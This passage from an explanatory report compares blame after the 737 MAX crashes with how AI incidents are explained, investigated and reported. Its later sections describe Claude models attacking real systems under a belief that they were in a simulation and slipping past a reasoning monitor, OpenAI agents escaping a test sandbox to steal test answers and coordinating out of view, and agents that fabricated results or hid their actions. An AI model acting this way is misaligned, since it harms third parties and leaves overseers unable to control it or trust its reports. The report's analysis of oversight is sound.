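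In its summary of the background, the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes" to MCAS. The judges did not have to decide the cause, and they did not accuse the pilots of flying badly, but their sentence about the cause leaves out the sensor and the design.

### Boeing's admission in the civil case

Families also sued Boeing for compensation. On 10 November 2021 Boeing and lawyers for the flight 302 families filed a joint agreement in Chicago. Boeing admitted that it had "produced an airplane that had an unsafe condition that was a proximate cause" of the families' losses, according to the Seattle Times report carried by AviationPros. A proximate cause is one connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

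Boeing also promised not to argue at any compensation trial that "any other person or entity" was liable. It agreed not to "ascribe fault to" the captain or first officer, in wording quoted by FlightGlobal. That wording only barred Boeing from blaming the pilots at these trials, although The Seattle Times reported it as an explicit agreement that they were not at fault. The promise did not bind accident investigators, and a year later the NTSB criticised the crew's use of trim and thrust.

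The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved the arrangement on 15 November in its *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021). The admission applied only to the flight 302 cases. The order also dismissed the participating families' claims against two suppliers, Rosemount Aerospace and Rockwell Collins.

In return for accepting liability, Boeing avoided punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. The families no longer had to prove liability, but their lawyers also had to stop gathering evidence about it. The civil cases would therefore never produce a court-tested account of who at Boeing had known what.

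### The jury awards and the victims' fund

Boeing settled nearly all the claims confidentially. La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) reports that three flight 302 cases had reached a jury verdict by August 2026. In November 2025 a jury awarded $28.45 million to a victim's widower. In May 2026 the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American, received $49.5 million. In August a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, a UN World Food Programme engineer. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) also reported the August award.

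These juries set compensation and did not decide what caused the crash. At the Stumo trial, Boeing's lawyer told the court that the two sides disagreed only about the amount. The larger award in that case therefore does not mean the jury found Boeing more to blame for Stumo's death than for the others.

The trials mattered to some families for reasons other than money. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing admit full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time. After her case, two claims over flight 302 remained open. Boeing had settled the last Lion Air claim in February 2026.

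The $444.5 million from the 2025 agreement is in addition to the $500 million from 2021 and goes into a separate fund for the families of all 346 victims. Each estate receives an equal share, about $1.28 million. On 1 September 2026, a law firm representing 93 clients announced that payments were about to begin, according to aviation journalist Matt Ryan's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026).

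### Too late for the second flight

Every legal outcome came long after the 132 days between the crashes.

| Event | Date | Days after the Lion Air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian Airlines crash | 10 March 2019 | 132 |
| Criminal charge and first agreement | 7 January 2021 | 801 |
| Order on Boeing's civil liability | 15 November 2021 | 1,113 |
| Forkner's acquittal | 23 March 2022 | 1,241 |
| Ruling that fraud caused the crashes | 21 October 2022 | 1,453 |
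| Dismissal of the criminal charge | 6 November 2025 | 2,565 |
| Fifth Circuit ruling | 31 March 2026 | 2,710 |

Even a faster prosecution would have come too late to protect the passengers of flight 302. Only regulators, airlines and Boeing could have acted in time. The criminal investigation began only around the time of the second crash, according to O'Connor's ruling. The Department of Justice wrote that Boeing's response then frustrated its work for six months, longer than the interval between the crashes. The FAA, by contrast, issued its emergency directive nine days after the Lion Air crash.

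Prosecution can protect later passengers by deterring other companies or forcing the prosecuted company to change. The evidence that it did so in Boeing's case is mixed. Boeing created a board safety committee and reorganised its engineers, but the Justice Department concluded in 2024 that the company's anti-fraud programme was still inadequate.

### Two employees and the company

Forkner's place in the criminal case resembles the pilots' place in Boeing's November 2018 statement. He was supposed to pass information to the AEG, and his messages, like the pilots' control inputs, survived in a dated record. But the AEG was also misinformed because Boeing's engineers had changed MCAS without updating the document they sent to Forkner's group, and because the FAA staff who knew about the change worked in a different office from those who set the training.

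Forkner was also under pressure from his superiors. In November 2016 he wrote that the programme had directed his team "to not create any differences" that might require more training. Prosecutors included that message in the facts that Boeing admitted. It shows that the company wanted to avoid more training, which the deception helped it do, but not that managers knew the AEG had been misled. Nobody explored the effect of this pressure at Forkner's trial, and the engineering flaws in MCAS were not part of the case. Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer, told the Seattle Times that Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but was a scapegoat.

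Charging people with fraud is only partly comparable to blaming the pilots, because fraud requires intent. Prosecutors had to identify people who knew the truth and concealed it. If Loffing's testimony was accurate, Forkner withheld important information, because simulator training could have helped both crews. Prosecutors also charged Boeing, which paid to resolve the charge.

The 2021 agreement still shifted attention partly from the system to individuals. It attributed the offence to two employees and cleared senior management, much as Boeing's public statement had directed attention to mechanics and pilots. If Forkner had sent the AEG an accurate email, crews would probably have been better trained, but MCAS would still have acted on data from one faulty sensor.

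In 2025, prosecutors described the offence more broadly, writing that Boeing had deceived the AEG "through its employees". Cassell maintained that the conspiracy reached the top of the company. Boeing never stood trial on the criminal charge, so no jury tested his claim or the department's earlier assurance about senior management.

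## How a first ambiguous AI failure could be explained in the same way

MCAS followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning, but writers have used the MAX crashes as a warning about AI since 2019. Some treat MCAS itself as AI, while others draw lessons about oversight that would apply to any automatic system.

### Comparisons people have already made

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the Lion Air crash as *Incident 3* and names Boeing as the alleged developer of an AI system. An annotator added that it was "unclear" whether MCAS relied on machine learning or on sophisticated rules. The database groups later incidents with the same cause under the first, so the Ethiopian crash appears in the same entry, as a "variant" that no editor had reviewed. This avoids duplication, but anyone counting entries will count the two crashes as one incident and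 miss the recurrence that led regulators to ground the MAX.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that also classifies MCAS as AI. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) bases this on the fact that MCAS "makes automated decisions based on sensor data", which is also true of a household thermostat. Software generated this entry and a second one, the OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), and the OECD warns readers not to report either as its official view. A columnist in Fleet Maintenance, a trade magazine for commercial vehicles, similarly described the MAX's main problem as handing control to AI.

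In a commentary summarised by HealthExec, John Mongan and Marc Kohli, two radiologists at the University of California, San Francisco, warned that automation meant to improve safety can cause harm when it malfunctions, and that its effects depend on how people implement it, whatever the designers intended. The comparison with MCAS holds whether or not MCAS counts as AI. Quartz's *What the autonomous vehicles industry should learn from the Boeing 737 Max* drew a lesson about regulation from the crashes, which stronger oversight could apparently have prevented.

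A writer in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, attributes the crashes to management. The writer argues that Boeing's staff were not "stumped by the complexity or unpredictability of a new technology", but put profits before safety and did not speak out loudly enough. This is a good objection to using the MAX as evidence that complex software is unpredictable. It matters less when comparing how organisations explain a first accident, because managers can also misjudge an accident involving simple software.

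### Four conditions to look for

Four features of the MAX case helped a one-sided explanation survive until the second crash. Each can be checked in other cases:

1. **A human is the designated safeguard.** The developer or operator relies on a particular person to catch the system's failures, as Boeing relied on pilots. Manuals, terms of use and safety assessments usually make this clear.
2. **Several partial causes are true.** The harm required both a human error and a flaw in the system, so an account that mentions only one of them can be accurate and still mislead.
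3. **The developer holds the decisive evidence.** Outsiders cannot properly test the explanation without the developer's records or cooperation.
4. **An interim measure lets use continue.** People keep using the system while they wait for a permanent repair, as airlines did after the checklist reminder.

The evidence about Boeing illustrates the third condition well. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023), a teaching case from MIT's business school, notes that the company's engineers and test pilots had known about "the MCAS problem" well before the crashes. The phrase is broad, since different employees knew different parts of the problem. The public learned that employees had known about it only through internal messages that Boeing later gave to the Justice Department and Congress.

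A one-sided explanation is plausible when a person was expected to catch the failure and the failure had several true causes. The developer's control of the evidence delays any correction, and the interim measure determines how many people are at risk until then. These four conditions come from a single case, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a second accident follows. Investigators probably get the explanation right the first time in many incidents that meet all four.

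### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the nearest operator. It can happen by accident, without anyone planning a cover-up.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. Misled by their instruments, the operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency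 pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted.

Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this account left out that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and that managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the same pipe.

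Elish's second case is Air France flight 447, which the NTSB also compared with the MAX crashes. She argues that the certification rules direct blame to pilots. Under those rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that counts as having malfunctioned. The compliance reviews of MCAS between the two MAX crashes had a similar weakness.

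Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that the dose had not been delivered, so technicians gave it again. They could learn of the fault only from patients who reported pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to take the blame straight after a well-publicised accident, and when they could see that something was wrong.

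The Lion Air pilots were in that more exposed position because they could feel the heavy column and see the trim wheel turning, but had no information about the function that was moving it. Boeing's public statement of November 2018 fits Elish's description well, but the FAA's directive of the same month does not, because it declared the aircraft type unsafe. Boeing was already redesigning the software, so a company can evidently repair its technology while publicly leaving the operators to take the blame.

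The concept does not specify how little control an operator must have had for it to apply. Elish applies it even to motorists who ran into the back of Google's self-driving test cars, because the cars may have driven more cautiously than people expected. That reasoning is speculative, and a standard this loose could cover almost anyone near a machine. Her evidence consists of accidents she selected and press coverage of them, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

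### Whom people blame when a human and a machine both err

Experiments provide a partial test. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In their first study, 786 Americans recruited online read about a car with two drivers. One drove, and the other monitored and could intervene. Each could be a human or a machine.

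Each participant read two stories. In one, the main driver was on a safe course and the monitor steered the car into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on scales up to 100. The researchers combined the two ratings.

When only the monitor had erred, participants blamed it heavily whether it was a machine (an average of 84) or a human (87). When a human and a machine had both erred, the human received 73 to 78 and the machine 53 to 57. A machine that shared the car with another machine received about 68 for the same mistake, so sharing control with a human reduced the blame on the machine by 11 to 15 points.

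Awad and Levine (2020) published the finished research, with five studies, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The last column below shows how much more blame the human received when both drivers had erred.

| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra blame on the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 points |
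| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | Realistic newspaper articles, nationally representative sample | 2.6 points |

The difference was in the same direction every time, but in the largest and most representative sample it was 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. Awad and Levine warn that juries may put too little pressure on manufacturers when a driver has also made a mistake. They may be right, but such a small difference is weak evidence for this. They also note that participants knew the crashes were imaginary, whereas the public would hear about a real one through emotional coverage and other people's opinions.

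The MAX crashes resemble both of the stories in the experiment. MCAS intervened wrongly while the pilots were flying a safe course, as in the story where participants blamed the machine. The pilots then failed to correct the error, as in the story where both made mistakes. How a reader saw the crash would depend on which part they heard about. Boeing's November 2018 statement made the pilots' possible mistake easier to see than the machine's.

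A Dutch study supports Elish more strongly. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gave 250 people a description of a car that had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly prompted the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Each participant read one of five versions. In one, the driver was attentive. In the other four, the driver was distracted briefly or for longer, either by choice or because their mind had wandered.

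Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but blamed them slightly more than attentive ones. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no clear difference. In the researchers' statistical model, the driver received about 65 points more blame than the car and 56 more than its manufacturer. If people react to real accidents in this way, explaining that an operator had little chance of recovering, as Boeing's critics did for the pilots, may do little to reduce the blame.

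Other researchers found the reverse. A team led by Peng Liu at Tianjin University found that people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers however hard the situation was. That study compared a machine driver with a human one, though, and not how people divide the blame when the two share a car.

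Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people, using stories that included medical and military decisions. The humans and machines in the stories acted independently, and neither supervised the other. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. If the same happens after a real accident, an accurate report of a pilot's mistake might reduce the blame on the software even if the report didn't mention the software.

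AI systems that choose their own methods may attract more blame than driving software. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who told an AI system to make money, which the system did by stealing from bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second study, participants who read that the user had ordered the theft gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the story also included the developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of a cause than before, but their view of the AI did not change.

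So people do not always blame the human. They seem most likely to do so when the human had a duty to supervise and failed in it, and developers often describe the human's role as supervision. All the experiments are a limited guide to a first accident because the researchers told participants exactly what each party had done. After a real accident, the public has to rely on incomplete accounts, some from people with a stake in who is blamed.

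### Three AI cases

The four conditions apply unevenly to one accident from 2018 and two cases from 2026.

| Condition | Uber test car | Minab school strike | Claude incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human is the safeguard | Yes, the safety driver | Yes, according to a developer | No, the main barrier was technical |
| Several partial causes are true | Yes | Reported but not established | Yes |
| The developer holds the decisive evidence | Partly | No, the military does | Yes |
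| An interim measure lets use continue | No, Uber suspended its tests | Unknown | Partly |

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Elish describes how the first headlines focused on a self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian, but attention moved to the safety driver within days, after the public could watch footage of her looking down just before the impact. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault".

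Two months later the NTSB, which also investigates some road accidents, said in a preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly and that Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while the car drove itself. The Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped the car in time, but they were also off.

The NTSB's final report, in November 2019, gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. The NTSB's format separates a probable cause from contributing factors, unlike KNKT's unranked list for Lion Air, and this makes it easier to read the driver's lapse as the main cause and Uber's failures as secondary.

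A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, as Awad and Levine note. Prosecutors in another county charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Like the MAX crashes, this case involved a human safeguard and several true causes. If anything, the driver's role was clearer than a pilot's, because watching the car was her whole job. But people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber chose to rely on one person to do it. She bore the criminal responsibility for a failure that the company had made more likely. However, her lapse was more serious than anything investigators found in the Lion Air cockpit, so she does not fit easily into Elish's category of someone with little control.

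The aftermath differed from that of the first MAX crash. Uber suspended its road tests, so the public was not exposed to the same software while investigators worked. The company's logs were essential evidence, but the NTSB obtained and published the most important facts within about two months. The police chief's early remark misdescribed the cause, but nobody had to rely on it to decide whether the cars were safe to keep using.

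### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. During the war, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

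Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported Palantir's reply that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

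Amodei's first point treats a human as the safeguard, but leaves open whether that person could do the job. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every minute and a half. That rate is a reason to ask what the final check consisted of, just as the MAX crashes were a reason to ask how often crews could stop MCAS in time. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target, since many people can work at once and may have prepared the list earlier.

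Outdated intelligence and a failure of the AI system could also both have contributed. MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it, but it acted on a false sensor reading. Likewise, if Maven presented old information about the building as current, both the information and Maven would be causes. If officers chose the target without Maven, the AI may have been irrelevant. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell which of these happened.

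The case differs most clearly from the MAX in who has access to the evidence. Boeing could have explained MCAS to the public at any time, but Amodei apparently could not find out what his company's model had done. The military holds the records and also made the decision, so it has an interest in the result. Officials could blame the analysts who failed to update a file, which would protect the software, or over-reliance on AI, which might draw attention away from commanders who ignored warnings.

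### The Claude incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar incident, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

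Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software and setup around a model, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. By Anthropic's account, the models had mostly treated real systems as part of an exercise because people had wrongly told them that everything was simulated.

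Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened without the misconfiguration. But the July report also contained evidence that the misconfiguration did not fully explain them. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Another wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic called that model's conduct less than ideal.

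The company's position changed over the next six weeks. TechSpot reported that Anthropic had described a "failure of operational security" and conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned". In September Anthropic published a full assessment, in which it added a fourth incident and judged the models' behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements as evidence of what they believed.

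Experiments on the models had helped change its mind. Researchers restarted a model from partway through an incident, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. In the most serious case, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

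In July, Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model stopped once it identified its target as real, though the company warned against reading much into three incidents. When researchers used the same method to rerun that model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck. Boeing had drawn similar reassurance from the crew of 28 October 2018, who landed safely with the same fault the day before the crash. In both cases, one good outcome looked like evidence that a safeguard worked, but repeated trials were needed to show how often it would.

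Two of the four conditions clearly fit. The causes were mixed, and Anthropic held nearly all the evidence, since the first two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. But no human operator had the job of stopping the models. The July account attributed the failure to Anthropic's own procedures and its contractor's, and the company promised to fix the problems as if it alone were responsible. This is not a moral crumple zone in the usual sense, because no individual took the blame. The account still did not blame the technology, and a faulty test setup is easier to repair and less alarming to customers than a faulty model.

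Anthropic's error was also almost the opposite of the FAA's. The FAA largely understood how MCAS had failed but underestimated the urgency. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, but its first account of the cause was incomplete. That could have mattered later, because properly isolating the test environments would have protected only the tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online. Testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfiguration could not explain the incident.

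Anthropic corrected its account without waiting for a disaster, which is the clearest difference from the MAX case. It had the records and could rerun the events, and it had agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with access to transcripts and staff. Outsiders still depended heavily on the company's willingness to re-examine the events and publish an unflattering answer.

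Customers meanwhile kept using Claude models with safeguards that the tests had left out. In July Anthropic said these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. By September it had checked and found that one set of filters would have stopped all three original incidents and another would have stopped two. A newer monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the model had reasoned that everything was simulated and this led the monitor to the same conclusion. There is no sign that the FAA put its own interim measure, the checklist reminder, through a comparable test with ordinary crews before the second crash.

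## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Given the same sensor reading, speed and flap setting, MCAS moved the stabilizer the same way every time, so investigators could recreate the Lion Air failure in a simulator and only the crew's response would vary. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) can act differently even under the same conditions. This makes a first failure involving an agent harder to explain than the Lion Air crash was, though some other differences make it easier.

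### Replaying the failure

A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random from several likely continuations, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge within a few words. An agent that deletes a file in one run may leave it alone in the next. A single replay without a failure is therefore almost no evidence that the model is sound.

The AI model involved in an incident may also no longer be available to investigators. After the Lion Air crash, every other MAX still had the same software, but developers often replace AI models within months, and some incidents involve versions that outsiders never had. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models included an unreleased research prototype, according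 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. Investigators can examine such a case only if someone has kept the earlier version.

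The biggest advantage AI investigators have is probably that they can rerun an incident a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, if they have the right version of the model and a copy of its surroundings. Nobody can do that with a crash, and even the simulator sessions of December 2018 needed a room full of specialists. Anthropic reran its own incidents and found that one model's decision to stop had probably been luck. The FAA had to assume that one crew in 100 would fail, whereas a developer can measure the equivalent rate for its model.

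Rerunning an AI model tests only the model, so someone still has to find out how often the people around it catch its errors. Models can also behave better when they detect a test, which makes good results from reruns weaker evidence than bad ones.

### Records and resemblance

Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, and a fatal crash normally starts an official inquiry under Annex 13. No treaty requires similar records or inquiries for AI. The developer or its customer usually holds the logs, and either may delete them on a routine schedule before anyone realises that they matter.

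When an AI agent's logs survive, they can be more informative than flight data. They may show every file the agent opened and the reasoning it wrote, while no flight recorder could show why the captain of flight 610 didn't mention the trim when he handed over control. But a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted, as Anthropic conceded about its own July report.

A crash is also harder to miss than misbehaviour by an AI. The Decoder reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. At least a week passed between their first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

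The two MAX crashes were easy to match, but AI failures with the same cause may look quite different from each other. A model that has learned to finish a task by any means might break into a server one day and invent a test result another day, and the people affected would have no reason to connect the two. In a May 2026 report, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments, and others had fabricated results or hidden what they had done. Investigators who count such incidents by type of harm could miss a shared cause, but if they group them all as "misbehaviour", they could assume a shared cause that doesn't exist.

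Developers can get around this by searching their transcripts for similar behaviour that harmed nobody, which is how Anthropic found its cases. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a tendency found in one copy is present in all of them. The Lion Air sensor was miscalibrated on only one aircraft, which made it easier to regard the whole accident as a local problem.

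### What developers must report

Three laws now require developers to report some AI incidents, or soon will.

| Law | Applies | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In practice, from December 2027 | 15 days, shorter for the gravest cases | National authorities or the AI Office |
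| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |

The European Union's AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must also track and document the incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of an incident's causes. This rule is close to what an accident investigator would ask for, but it will have little effect for some time, because in 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August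 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists record-keeping and incident reporting among the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement formally covers only sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the duty to keep logs. Incident reporting falls under Article 73, outside those sections, but that article applies only to systems that the postponed sections define as high-risk. The nearest European equivalent of a flight recorder rule therefore won't take effect for another year.

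California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, gives the two deadlines in the table. Developers and members of the public can file incident reports confidentially through a state website (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after redacting what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

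New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Its 72-hour reporting deadline differs markedly from California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Davis Polk notes that all frontier developers must report, while the Act's heaviest obligations apply only to the largest.

These reports will contain little evidence. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the contents of a New York report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives a similar list for California. Neither list includes transcripts or a preserved copy of the model. A developer could meet such a requirement with an account that is accurate but slanted, as Boeing's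 statement of November 2018 was.

SB 53's thresholds for reporting are also high. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue for or against having to report a similar incident. An early warning is likely to be similarly ambiguous.

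None of the three laws creates an independent body like KNKT, whose sole task is to find causes. The EU's AI Office comes closest. It can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment also gave the Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But the Office enforces the Act, so its inquiries will tend to focus on compliance, which was a poor guide to safety in the MAX case. Existing agencies keep their powers, and the NTSB could investigate an AI fault in a car or an aircraft. Legislators can also hold hearings. On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held one on AI agent attacks, according to *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

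### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

For now, most independent scrutiny of an AI incident depends on the company inviting it. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described how the agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral party to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".

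METR wants much more than six days for an investigation. According to The Decoder, it proposes that investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, they would also remove parts of the training data and check whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts sooner, much as Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report.

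Outside evaluators gained more access to Anthropic in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's August report when they assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. On 15 October, the company announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can still require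 them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers this and to describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore knew how much they were taking on trust, but they could not check the reasoning.

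OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme that followed appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

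*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's pilot in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides any requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Hugging Face incident involved such a model. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, a safeguard that Boeing's board lacked at the time of the crashes.

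Interviews are a further weak point. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An accident investigator who needed Boeing's confirmation before publishing an engineer's account would have had a much harder job. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the pilot programme is welcome but falls short of Altman's promise, which seems right. Most of this work also concerns a model's general tendencies, and an embedded evaluator has no automatic right to investigate the next incident.

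### A worked example

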